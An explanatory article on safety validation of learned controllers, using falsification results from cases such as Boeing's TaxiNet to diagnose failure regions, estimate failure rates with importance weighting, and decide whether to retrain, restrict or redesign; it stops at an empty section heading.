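# Using falsification results to retrain learned controllers and restrict where they operate

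## What falsification finds and how its results are used

Falsification is a search for conditions under which a system breaks its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Engineers apply it to machines that sense and act in the physical world, such as cars, aircraft and ships. They mostly work in simulation, because many of the tests would be too dangerous or too slow to run on real machines. They usually treat the system as a black box, setting the conditions and recording what happens without needing access to its inner workings. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with formal verification, which can prove that no failure exists but needs a mathematical model of the system and often cannot handle large systems.

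Large neural networks are a common reason for resorting to black-box search. In a learned controller, a trained model chooses the actions or supplies the estimates they depend on. Developers train the model on examples or by trial and error. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* that neither method generally guarantees that the controller will still behave well in unusual situations. Falsification can find some of the situations where it fails, and engineers then have to decide what to do about them.

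### The controller and its loop

In some systems, a neural network handles only perception, and ordinary code controls the system. One example is TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed to steer an aircraft along a runway. From an image taken by a camera on the right wing, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. A hand-written controller then turns those two numbers into a steering command. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) took TaxiNet through a complete round of falsification and repair, which is the main example below.

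Other networks choose actions, such as the one that Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) trained in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* to set a vessel's acceleration and turning at sea. They used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Repairing such a network differs from repairing one that estimates an aircraft's position from runway pictures, because the correct answer for each picture is the aircraft's true position, whereas nobody can simply look up the correct rudder movement for a vessel in a given encounter.

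Both cases require testing the closed loop, in which the controller, the machine it steers and the environment run together so that each action changes the next input. If TaxiNet misjudges one picture, the aircraft drifts a little, the next picture shows the runway from a slightly different place, and the error may fade or grow. Testing the network alone cannot show which will happen. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), a paper on the toolkit later used for TaxiNet, gives an example from simulated driving. A network was supposed to spot traffic cones in front of a broken-down car. When that car was orange, the network missed the cones, and the vehicle began its lane change too late and crashed. A test on still images would have recorded the missed detection but not the crash.

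### Specifications and robustness values

Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. A plain pass or fail on this requirement gives a search little to go on, because a run that wandered to 1.49 m looks the same as one that never left the line. So engineers compute a robustness value, a number for how far a run is from breaking the specification. Write $d(t)$ for the aircraft's distance from the centreline at time $t$. Then

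$$\rho = \min_t\,(1.5 - d(t)) = 1.5 - \max_t d(t).$$

A run whose largest deviation is 1.1 m scores 1.5 − 1.1 = +0.4, and a run that reaches 2.0 m scores 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5. A negative score means the run broke the specification. Such a run, together with its conditions, is a counterexample.

Most specifications are more complex, and engineers write them in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The robustness value follows from the formula by fixed rules. "Always" takes the minimum over time, "eventually" takes the maximum, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. Fremont and colleagues started the aircraft up to 8 m off the line in many of their tests, so they relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the line within 10 seconds and then stay within that distance, so only the deviation from the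 tenth second onwards counts. A run that starts 8 m out and has a largest deviation of 0.9 m in that period scores +0.6, but it scores −6.5 under the original requirement. Which runs count as failures depends on the formula, so it helps to read the formula before the failure count.

The number can also mislead a search. When a specification combines quantities on different scales, such as engine speed in thousands and road speed in tens, the larger one tends to dominate. Quantities that change in steps, such as the selected gear, create plateaus where the number stays the same and gives the search no direction. Rules of the form "if there is an encounter, then give way" hold trivially when no encounter occurs. To deal with this, Müller and colleagues scored the two halves separately, so that their search first pushed the vessels into an encounter and then looked for a failure to give way.

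### How the search works

A robustness value turns falsification into a minimisation problem of varying the simulation's conditions to try to bring the value below zero. If a run at noon scores +0.9 and one at three in the afternoon scores +0.2, it makes sense to set some of the next runs around three.

The search methods differ in how they use earlier results. Random sampling draws each set of test conditions independently of them. The cross-entropy method draws a batch, keeps the runs with the lowest robustness values, and shifts the distribution for the next batch towards them. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of the robustness value across the conditions and picks the next run where that model predicts a low value or is very uncertain. Evolutionary search keeps a population of test conditions and produces the next generation by combining and mutating those with the lowest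 robustness values.

Falsification requires simulations, and a detailed simulation can be slow. A surrogate, which is a faster learned model, can stand in for the system during the search. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) train a neural network or a decision tree on recorded runs and look for failures there. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) learn equations for how the system moves and compute the input that drives the robustness value lowest. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer experiments than optimisation methods that do not model the system's motion. Because a surrogate is wrong in places, some of the failures it predicts do not exist, so both groups replay each candidate on the actual system. When a candidate is spurious, Kötz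 and colleagues add the run to the training data and refit the surrogate.

Language models can also search for inputs that violate a specification. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, gave a model the specification, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of recent runs, and prompted it for the next input to try. For a specification that a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds, the model proposed full throttle and no braking, which violated the specification on the first attempt. A numerical optimiser cannot use the meaning of a name such as "throttle". The method matched or beat the best competing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark specifications. Its results were less consistent on systems with neural network controllers. It succeeded immediately in all ten runs on one specification, in one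 run of ten on another, and in none on two more. The group limited each run to 100 simulations, while the competition allows 1,500, so the lower limit may explain some of the failures.

### When the search comes back empty

A search that finds no counterexample does not show that none exists. In the comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, random sampling found no counterexample in any of its ten runs for six of the 21 specifications, while FReaK, a tool that searches a surrogate, found one in every run for the same six. One of these concerned an F-16's ground-avoidance system, for which FReaK needed only one simulation.

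Random runs support a limited statistical claim. Corso and colleagues treat each run as an independent trial that fails with unknown probability $p$, so the chance of no failures in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N$. With $p$ at 1% and $N$ at 300, this is about 5%, so 300 clean runs are fair evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. They are almost no evidence against a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, since 300 runs would miss it 99.7% of the time. The claim also holds only for the mix of conditions the engineers sampled from.

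A directed search does not support even that much without further correction, because it deliberately favours bad conditions. Falsification methods also tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one, and leave the rest of the space of possible failures unexplored (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024), so ten counterexamples may all be versions of the same problem.

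### Conditions that people can recognise

The choice of what to vary matters as much as the search method. Much research on neural networks concerns pixel-level perturbations, which are changes to individual pixels, often too small for a person to notice, that make a network give a wrong answer. Fremont and colleagues instead varied six parameters that are easy to interpret. Three described the aircraft's starting position and heading, and the others were cloud type, rain and time of day. The simulator then rendered images from these values.

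A counterexample in these terms is a set of conditions, such as eight in the morning, dark cloud, and 300 m down the runway. Engineers can recreate those conditions, collect more images like the one that caused the failure, or use the conditions to set an operating limit. Pixel-level tests can give some indication of how fragile a network is, but they are little help in deciding where a system may operate, because a pilot can't be told to avoid a particular pattern of pixel noise.

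However, the search only covers what somebody thought to describe. One of TaxiNet's problems was the aircraft's own shadow, which was not among the six quantities. It showed up indirectly, as a strange dependence on the time of day when the sky was clear, and people had to work out the reason.

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the designers intend a system or component to work safely, and standards bodies publish taxonomies for describing one. For example, Fremont and colleagues modelled a "nominal operating regime" for TaxiNet that covered daylight hours from 6 am to 6 pm, various kinds of cloud and rain, and starting positions within the first 2,000 m of the runway, at most 8 m from the centreline, with a heading within 30 degrees of the runway's direction.

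### Search, diagnose, change, retest

Falsification is only the first step of a cycle. TaxiNet shows the whole of it, including the parts that did not go well.

Fremont and colleagues simulated over 4,000 randomly drawn 30-second runs. The aircraft met the relaxed specification in only 55.2% of them and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. These rates depend on the mix of conditions the group chose. A real airport would have a different mix, presumably with fewer starts 8 m off the line.

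To diagnose the failures, the group plotted the robustness value against each condition in turn. Results were consistently bad in the early morning and on a stretch between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where the airport map showed another runway crossing and the pictures showed obscured markings. The poor results on clear afternoons were harder to explain, since the runway was brightly lit and the system did very well at noon. The group compared pictures and noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the frame shortly after noon. When they reran the clear-sky tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. To find out which component was at fault, they then repeated the failed runs with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. Every run now met the specification, which showed that the failures came from the network and not the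 steering code, at least in these cases.

The group trained a new network on a training set the same size as the old one, but with pictures drawn from the full range of conditions.

In a retest of about 4,000 new runs, 82% met the specification and 3.9% left the runway. Performance no longer depended on time of day or cloud. Spreading the training conditions more evenly improved the figures to 83% and 0.6%. The network still performed poorly at the runway crossing, so the group trained another one with far more pictures from near the crossing and from the start of the runway, which gave 86% and 0.5%. At the crossing, the aircraft now rarely left the runway, though it still typically strayed by several metres. Over the rest of the runway, the new network did worse than its predecessors. This was a regression, meaning a loss of performance after a change in conditions that the system used to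 handle, and it would not have been visible from the improved overall score. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is nowhere near good enough for a safety-critical system.

They chose to retrain the system, but engineers could also restrict or redesign it. To restrict it, they could remove the runway crossing from its operational design domain, so that a pilot steers over that stretch. This exclusion works only if something enforces it in operation, usually a runtime monitor that checks whether the system is within its permitted conditions or about to leave them. To redesign it, they could use a more complex network, which Fremont and colleagues suggest as a next step, or add a second source of position data that does not depend on painted lines.

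What engineers need to retest depends on whether they retrain the network, redesign the system, or exclude the conditions where it fails. After retraining, they should start with the old counterexamples but also check the conditions that used to work. A redesign may require a new search, because a new component can fail where the old one did not. An exclusion leaves the network unchanged, so engineers have to test whether the monitor detects a crossing into the excluded conditions early enough for the pilot to take over.

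## Turning individual failures into a described failure region

Fremont and colleagues' first round of tests on TaxiNet produced roughly 1,800 failed runs. This count shows that something is wrong, but not what to fix or rule out. For that, an engineer needs a failure region, a described set of conditions in which failures are much more frequent than elsewhere, such as "starting between 1,350 and 1,500 m down the runway".

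TaxiNet in 2020 was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy, so its failure rates are no guide to those of current systems. It is still a good case, partly because Boeing did not tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps. The Berkeley group later trained its own copy of the network and repeated the experiments, in case differences between the two sites' computers had affected the results. The findings were qualitatively the same, and the published figures come from the repeated experiments.

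### Replaying the failure on the real system

To diagnose a counterexample found on a surrogate, engineers first replay it on the system itself. In one example from Kötz and colleagues, the surrogate predicted a robustness of −2.13 and the replay gave −2.014, which confirmed the failure.

A surrogate can be wrong because it learned the system's motion badly, but the mathematics of the search can also produce spurious counterexamples. The minimum and maximum in a robustness value are awkward for optimisers that follow slopes, so Kötz and colleagues use smooth approximations. For the minimum of the values $a_1, \dots, a_m$, they compute

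$$-\frac{1}{k}\log\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-k a_i},$$

which approaches the true minimum as $k$ grows. They set $k$ to 2. Suppose a run has a margin of +0.2 at two moments and much larger margins at all others. Its true minimum is +0.2, but the formula gives about −0.15, so the optimiser reports a violation that never happened. Replaying the run and computing the exact robustness value exposes the mistake.

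Replay does not identify failures caused by invalid test inputs, which *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) also calls "spurious". Such a failure can show that a system needs a guard against bad inputs, for example from a faulty sensor. But the test does not exercise the system's main function, and its failure can give a misleading view of what the system can do, so it belongs in a separate list.

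Some simulations also contain randomness, so a controller can pass on one run and fail on the next under the same conditions. A single passing replay does not rule out failure. It makes more sense to repeat the run several times and record how often the controller fails.

The TaxiNet group ran the actual network and steering code in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, so they didn't need a surrogate. They still had to check that the simulator's settings worked as labeled. X-Plane seemed to draw rain only when the rain setting was at about 25% or higher, so they sampled rain values between 25% and 100%. With lower values, they would have recorded dry images as rainy.

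### Checking that some controller could have avoided it

The specification "do not crash" is easy to violate. Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, give the example of a very slow car cutting in ahead of a fast one. If it cuts in close enough, the fast car will hit it whatever the fast car's controller does, so retraining on that run is pointless.

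Whether braking can prevent a crash depends on the gap and on how hard the controller may brake. The model car has a mass of 1,462 kg and a maximum braking force of about 11,480 N, so it can brake at about 7.9 m/s². Suppose it is travelling at 25 m/s when a car doing a steady 5 m/s cuts in. While the model car slows to 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by at least 20² / (2 × 7.9), or about 25 m, ignoring drag and reaction time. If the slow car cuts in 20 m ahead, no controller can prevent the crash by braking. If it cuts in 40 m ahead, hard braking is enough. However, Chou and colleagues' specification also limits braking to a comfortable 4,300 N or so. At that limit the gap shrinks by about 68 m, so a controller that must obey it cannot avoid the crash by braking even in the 40 m case.

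For more complicated situations, Chou and colleagues compute a controlled invariant set. This is a set of safe states in which the controller always has some action that keeps the system inside the set, whatever the environment does. Let $x$ be the state, $u$ the controller's action, $d$ the disturbance (here, how the car in front speeds up or brakes) and $F$ the function that gives the next state. A set $S$ is controlled invariant if

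$$\forall x \in S\;\; \exists u \in U\;\; \forall d \in D:\; F(x,u,d) \in S.$$

The order of the symbols means that the action has to work against every disturbance within the assumed bounds $D$, not just the one that occurs. A better controller would have prevented any violation in a run that starts inside such a set.

They also compute the opposite set, the states from which a hostile environment can force a violation whatever the controller does. A failure that starts there is weak evidence against the controller. Because the calculations are conservative, some states can fall in neither set.

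Engineers can also use the invariant set to choose test conditions. If a run starts inside the set and fails, some controller could have avoided that failure. Chou and colleagues tested several cruise controllers this way, with the car in front braking as hard as their model allowed. Three naively designed proportional controllers, which act in proportion to the current speed error, broke the specification in every run that started in the interior of the set. A predictive controller that planned eight steps ahead broke it in 25% of such runs.

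This method needs equations for how the system moves, and computing the sets is practical mainly when those equations are simple. Other groups use rougher tests. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) separates avoidable from unavoidable collisions at simulated intersections by asking what would have happened if the vehicle had acted differently. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses a model of a skilled and attentive human driver as the standard, and reports that the share of collisions judged preventable depends strongly on the choice of driver model.

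*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found that most of the studies it covered did not consider whether the failure was avoidable. The share of avoidable failures can vary widely. In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), an approximate test classed as avoidable about 24% of the collisions from one search method with the simulator's built-in autopilot driving, and 84% of those from another method with a learned controller driving. Both the method and the controller differed, so the comparison does not show which caused the gap, but a raw count of collisions would not have shown the gap at all.

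Fremont and colleagues limited their TaxiNet tests to starting positions and headings from which the aircraft could always reach the centreline within the permitted 10 seconds, so that failures would be avoidable. Their later search for the faulty component gave direct evidence of this.

### Finding the component at fault

When an aircraft steered using TaxiNet leaves the centreline, the network may have misjudged the aircraft's position, or the steering code may have responded badly to a good estimate. To find out which, the group reran the failed runs with the steering code receiving the true distance and heading from the simulator. All of them now met the specification, so the failures depended on the network's errors and could be avoided with the existing steering code. If some runs had still failed, the group would have had to examine the steering code or ask whether the specification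 was achievable.

Fremont and colleagues ran this test near the end of their diagnosis, but it is usually worth running earlier, because studying runway pictures helps little if the fault is in the steering code. The result also does not prove that the steering code could not be improved. A controller that gave less weight to sudden jumps in the estimates might have tolerated some of the same errors.

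A large network error on an image does not always mean that the closed-loop system will fail. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tested on TaxiNet whether failures could be found from prediction error alone, without running the closed loop. This method labeled some states unsafe because the network's error there was large, but the aircraft taxied from them without failing. Engineers who relied on it would have wrongly included those states in the failure region.

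Another TaxiNet analysis, *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), made the comparison with perfect perception over a whole range of states instead of a list of failed runs. It computed the set of states from which the aircraft would end up in a violation, once with the real network and once with ideal position estimates. The vision component is responsible for any state that is only in the real network's set. Many of these states lay near the edges of the runway. The analysis linked other failures to the camera's off-centre position and to runway markings, which the network mistook for the centreline, according to the 2024 paper.

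Engineers usually cannot replace the output of a network that chooses actions with a true value, but they can replace its sensor readings with true values to test whether sensing is at fault. They can also repeat the failed run with a different controller. If that controller succeeds, the failure was avoidable, and the original network's choice of actions is the most likely cause.

### Finding what the failures have in common

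An error table, with a row for each failure and a column for each feature that might matter, helps to find conditions that failures share. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, built such tables for a network that detects cars in computer-generated road scenes. Some columns held values that the image generator set directly, such as brightness and the position of each car, and others held descriptions that people find easier to use, such as the colour of a car or the word "forest".

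The analysis depends on whether a feature's values have a natural order. For unordered features, such as car models and types of scene, Dreossi and colleagues identified the combinations that occurred most often. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car facing away from the camera and the other cars facing the camera. They summarised this as a failure to detect white cars driving away on forest roads.

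That is a useful lead, but 13 out of 500 is weak evidence. A table of only failures cannot show how often the same combination appeared in pictures the network handled correctly. If 2.6% of all the pictures showed such a scene, the network had no special difficulty with it.

The analysis of the ordered features has a similar problem. Dreossi and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out. In the same 500 counterexamples, the first car's sideways position (0.74), brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44) had the largest values, so they concluded that the network was sensitive to changes in these features. But a wide spread can also mean, as they say elsewhere in the paper, that failures occur at every brightness, in which case brightness hardly matters. Adding the successful runs to the table would help decide between these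 two interpretations.

A better test of a pattern is whether it predicts new failures. In a further experiment, Dreossi and colleagues restricted their sampling to the conditions that an error table picked out. They found 329 misclassified pictures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for uniform random sampling. However, a Halton sequence, which spreads samples evenly across the range of conditions, found 287 without the table, so the gain over a good general-purpose method was modest.

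The TaxiNet group recorded every run in their table, passing or failing, with its conditions and robustness value. They could see the patterns in simple plots because there were only six parameters. They grouped the runs into half-hour bins by time of day and took the median robustness value of each bin. Early-morning runs failed consistently, while almost all late-morning runs passed.

Separate plots for different cloud types showed that cloud type and time of day interact. At 8 am, the system did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much worse under a clear sky. A plot of cloud type alone would have averaged these two effects and could have hidden both. Missing such interactions is the main weakness of looking at one parameter at a time, and the problem gets worse as the number of parameters grows.

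The plot of distance along the runway was the clearest. Performance was similar for all starting positions except those near the runway crossing at about 1,450 m, where the robustness value fell to around −30, meaning the aircraft strayed about 30 m beyond the permitted 1.5 m.

The plot shows only where each run started, and the aircraft then kept moving for 30 seconds. A run that started at 1,350 m presumably got into trouble further on, at the crossing. Turning such a plot into an operating limit requires converting the starting positions into the positions where the trouble occurs.

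Plots become impractical when there are many parameters, or when the input is video instead of a few settings. Clustering can group similar failures automatically. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) applied it to image sequences from a simulated office robot's collisions. The groups included thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and gaps that the robot had misjudged. Several matched failure types that people had previously identified by hand, which is some evidence that the groups are meaningful. Another option is to train a model to predict failure and express it as decision rules, as *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* does. A rule such as "dark cloud before 8:30 am" (an invented example) is easy to read, test and turn into a restriction.

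Engineers can also learn a failure distribution, which is a probability distribution over conditions, concentrated where failures occur. Fremont and colleagues did this for a retrained version of TaxiNet that still performed poorly at the crossing, using the cross-entropy method to shift the original mix of conditions towards failures. After about 1,200 runs, the distribution gave roughly 79% probability to starts between 1,400 and 1,600 m, 16% to those between 1,200 and 1,400 m, and 5% to the first 200 m. The search had automatically found the same regions where the plots showed the retrained network performing worst. The 79% is the probability of sampling a start between 1,400 and 1,600 m from the learned distribution, not the probability of failing there.

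A distribution like this covers a few chosen parameters. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model to generate whole sequences of disturbances that lead to failure, in problems with up to 1,200 dimensions. The model can supply varied examples of failure in spaces with too many dimensions to grid or plot, but someone still has to work out what the examples have in common.

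In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) look for the edges of failure regions, which the methods above do not aim to locate exactly. They fit a statistical model to pass-or-fail results and use it to choose three new tests in each round. The first is where the model is most uncertain. The second is on the predicted boundary, where the predicted chance of failure is one half. The third is inside a predicted failure region, with a preference for conditions that are likely in operation. They applied this method to a network that detects a runway from an approaching aircraft, varying the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. With two parameters, the result is a map of the failure regions and their edges.

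### Testing the suspected cause

TaxiNet takes only camera images as input, so its poor results on clear afternoons had to come from something in the images that changed with the time of day. The aircraft's shadow matched this pattern, because it moved across the frame during the afternoon and was much fainter under cloud.

To test this idea, Fremont and colleagues fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, using a Halton sequence to cover the day evenly with relatively few runs. They ran the test with and without shadows, changing nothing else. The results were steadier without shadows, which is strong evidence that shadows caused the afternoon fluctuations, at least in the simulator.

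Once engineers know the cause of the failures, they should describe the region in terms of it. "Clear afternoons" fits this runway, but on a runway that points in another direction, the shadow would enter the picture at different hours. A description such as "clear sky with the aircraft's shadow in view" should apply better to other runways, and it also shows what kind of pictures to collect for retraining.

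The group thought the other two problems were easy to explain, one by dim early-morning light and the other by the obscured markings at the intersection. Both explanations are plausible, and engineers could check them in the same way. They could brighten the morning scenes without changing the sun's position, or draw continuous markings across the intersection, and see whether the failures stop.

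A controlled test can also rule out a suspected cause of failure. The group originally included extra parameters for the position and appearance of a tyre mark on the runway, which seemed a likely source of confusion. Their experiments showed that the mark had a negligible effect, so they removed those parameters from the search.

### Estimating how often the failures occur in use

A directed search favours bad conditions, so the share of its runs that fail depends more on the search than on how the system performs in operation. To estimate the failure rate in operation, engineers need the exposure of each condition, the share of real operation that falls within it.

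In an invented example, a directed search makes 1,000 runs, 600 of them in a condition that accounts for only 5% of real operation. Of those 600 runs, 180 fail, compared with 4 of the other 400.

| Where the runs fell | Runs | Failures | Failure rate | Exposure | Contribution to the rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the condition | 600 | 180 | 30% | 5% | 1.50% |
| Elsewhere | 400 | 4 | 1% | 95% | 0.95% |
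| All runs | 1,000 | 184 | 18.4% | 100% | 2.45% |

The raw failure rate is 18.4%, while the estimated rate in use is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.45%. The condition accounts for 98% of the failures in the search but only about 61% of those expected in operation, so fixing it would solve less of the problem than the raw list suggests.

The general form of this correction is importance weighting. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of conditions $x$ in real operation and $q(x)$ the probability with which the search chose them. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. Moss and colleagues give the estimate from $n$ runs as

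$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i).$$

In the example, each run in the condition has a weight of 0.05/0.60, or about 0.083, and every other run has a weight of 0.95/0.40 = 2.375. The weighted failures add up to 180 × 0.083 + 4 × 2.375 ≈ 24.5, and dividing by 1,000 gives 2.45% again.

The estimate is only as accurate as the exposure figures. If the condition makes up 10% of operation instead of 5%, the estimated rate rises to 3.9%. Corso and colleagues note that the probabilities can come from experts or data, and Moss and colleagues suggest learning them from historical flight records. Engineers can also use these probabilities to find the most likely failure, meaning the failing conditions with the highest $p(x)$, and diagnose it first.

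Splitting the runs into two groups also assumes that, within each group, the search sampled conditions in the proportions that occur in use. If it also concentrated on the worst part of the condition, the 30% is too high. This is hard to correct for with many optimisers, because they pick the single most promising point each time, which leaves no $q(x)$ to divide by. When the same conditions always give the same result, Moss and colleagues avoid this problem by using their statistical model in place of the system. They predict a pass or a failure at each point of a 500 by 500 grid and weight each prediction by how likely those conditions are in operation. This requires no further simulations, but any error in the model carries over into the estimate.

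Strongly directed searches can also make it hard to estimate the failure rate for the original mix. TaxiNet's learned failure distribution, for example, gave only about 1% probability to a stretch of runway that had 70% in the original mix. If engineers drew 1,000 runs from the learned distribution to estimate the original mix's failure rate, each run on that stretch would have a weight of about 70. A single failure there would raise the estimate by 7 percentage points, and if none occurred, the stretch would add nothing to the estimate. Drawing part of the sample from the original mix limits the weights.

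The weights can also become very large in long runs where the search chooses a new disturbance at every step, because a run's weight is then the product of the ratios for all its steps. If each ratio is 1.05, the weight after 300 steps is over two million. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* addresses long runs by learning a sampling distribution that depends on the current state, and reports more accurate estimates than its baselines on four test systems. Any such estimate also needs a confidence bound, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator that gives one for a finite number of weighted runs.

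TaxiNet's original failure rate of 44.8% came from random sampling, so it needs no reweighting for the group's own mix of conditions. It would need reweighting for a real airport, partly because only 7.5% of runs in that mix started between 1,350 and 1,500 m, whereas an aircraft that taxies the full length of the runway always goes through the crossing.

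## Deciding whether to retrain, restrict or redesign

After diagnosis, engineers have a failure region, a suspected cause, a failure rate and an exposure. They can then retrain the controller, restrict its use or redesign the system. The cause usually rules out some of these options, and the choice among the rest depends on the failure rate and exposure.

### Whether the sensors carry the information

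Retraining helps only if the network's inputs contain the information it needs to get the answer right. If glare washes out a camera picture completely, a kerb and a flat pavement may look identical. Suppose 30% of such pictures show a kerb. Even the most accurate network possible would call them all flat and be wrong 30% of the time.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, split a network's error rate into parts that call for different remedies. Let $G$ be its error rate in operation, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. Let $G_{\text{arch}}$ be the lowest rate that any network with the same architecture could reach, and $G^*$ the lowest that any classifier could reach. Then

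$$G = \underbrace{(G - G_{\text{arch}})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{arch}} - G^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{G^*}_{\text{Bayes error}}.$$

In an invented example, a network is wrong 5% of the time, the best network of its architecture would be wrong 3% of the time, and the best possible classifier would be wrong 1% of the time. Retraining can remove at most two percentage points of error, and changing the architecture can remove at most another two. Removing the last percentage point requires better data or different inputs, such as a second sensor.

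Engineers can't measure these limits directly, but they can estimate them roughly. They can show people the sensor recordings from failed runs and ask for the right answer. If people can give it, the recordings contain the necessary information. Engineers can also train the network on twice and then four times as many examples from the failure region. If its error on new examples keeps falling, more data is worth collecting. If the error levels off well above human error, the architecture is more likely to be the cause.

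TaxiNet's runway crossing is an ambiguous case, because training on far more pictures of it only partly helped. The network may have been too simple to handle both the crossing and the rest of the runway, or the pictures may have contained too little information because the markings were obscured.

Retraining can't fix a failure caused by a physical limit. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of an object detector whose range is badly chosen for the operational design domain. Suppose a car's sensor can detect a stationary obstacle up to 40 m away, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At 25 m/s, it needs about 65 m to stop. If the sensor itself sets the 40 m limit, the engineers have to fit a longer-range sensor or keep the car below about 19 m/s.

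The fault can also lie in the specification. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses a car that fails to predict the behaviour of pedestrians hidden from view. The designers' description of the environment did not cover hidden areas, so the problem would exist with or without machine learning. The paper suggests adding hidden areas to that description and specifying how the car should behave near them. If the car uses learned models, its developers can also add such scenes to the training data, but that alone would not specify what the car should do there.

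### Whether the condition was rare in training

If the inputs are adequate, engineers should count how many training examples came from the failure region. A low count suggests an easy remedy, which is to add more data from that region. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, from inherent randomness, which it can't. Uncertainty about a condition that was rare in training is mostly of the first kind. TaxiNet's trouble with early mornings and cloud, which more varied training images fixed, was probably of this kind.

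If the region was already well represented in the training data and the network still fails there, more of the same data is unlikely to help. It makes more sense to check the labels first, then the sensors and the architecture.

### Whether the system can recognise the condition in time

A restriction only works if the condition can be predicted early enough to act. A fixed place such as a runway crossing is easy to predict from a map and the current position. Low sun is also fairly easy, since its direction follows from the time, date and location. A failure that depends on an unusual texture in the image is much harder to predict, especially if the only sensor that could detect the texture is the one it makes unreliable.

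*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) treats enforcing the operational design domain as part of safety, for example by having a vehicle refuse to start a mission outside it. A warning at the edge of the domain is another option, but *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) cautions that the edge can be difficult to detect. It suggests adding a safety margin by designing the system for somewhat wider conditions than it is expected to meet. If nothing can recognise the condition that causes the failure in advance, the remaining options are retraining, redesign or a much broader restriction, such as no operation in winter.

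### Exposure, severity and urgency

When exposure to the failure conditions is high, restriction removes a large part of the service and retraining brings more benefit. High severity favours restriction even when the conditions are rare. Exposure and severity need separate estimates, because the conditions in which a system fails most readily are not always those in which it fails worst.

Average path error can suggest a looser operating limit in situations where some failures are more severe. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, found an example in Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a car's path from camera images and writes a short explanation of each plan. They ran it on 1,996 recorded clips and degraded the images in eight ways, including four levels of noise. The average error stayed within 15% of normal up to a noise level of 50 across all clips and in lane keeping,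 and up to 70, the highest level tested, at stop signals. But when the disturbance changed the model's explanation, 11.8% of runs at stop signals fell into the two worst bands of path deviation, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping.

The evidence for the looser limit is thin, since only 56% of the statistical resamples for stop signals supported the level of 70. The severity bands measure how far the planned path moved on recorded clips, so they do not show how many collisions would have followed. Still, a single noise limit for all driving would restrict some situations more than necessary and hide the difference in severity.

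Severity also affects how engineers should retrain. Ellis and colleagues point out that stopping a car needlessly is usually less harmful than hitting a pedestrian, so training can penalise the second error more heavily. In the glare example, a network trained this way would treat every washed-out picture as a possible kerb and stop. The robot would be safer but would no longer operate in glare, so retraining would in effect have restricted where it can be used.

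Urgency favours restriction because an operator can often stop trips in a particular condition within days. Retraining requires data and retesting, and adding a sensor may require new hardware on every vehicle.

### Where ISO 21448 places these changes

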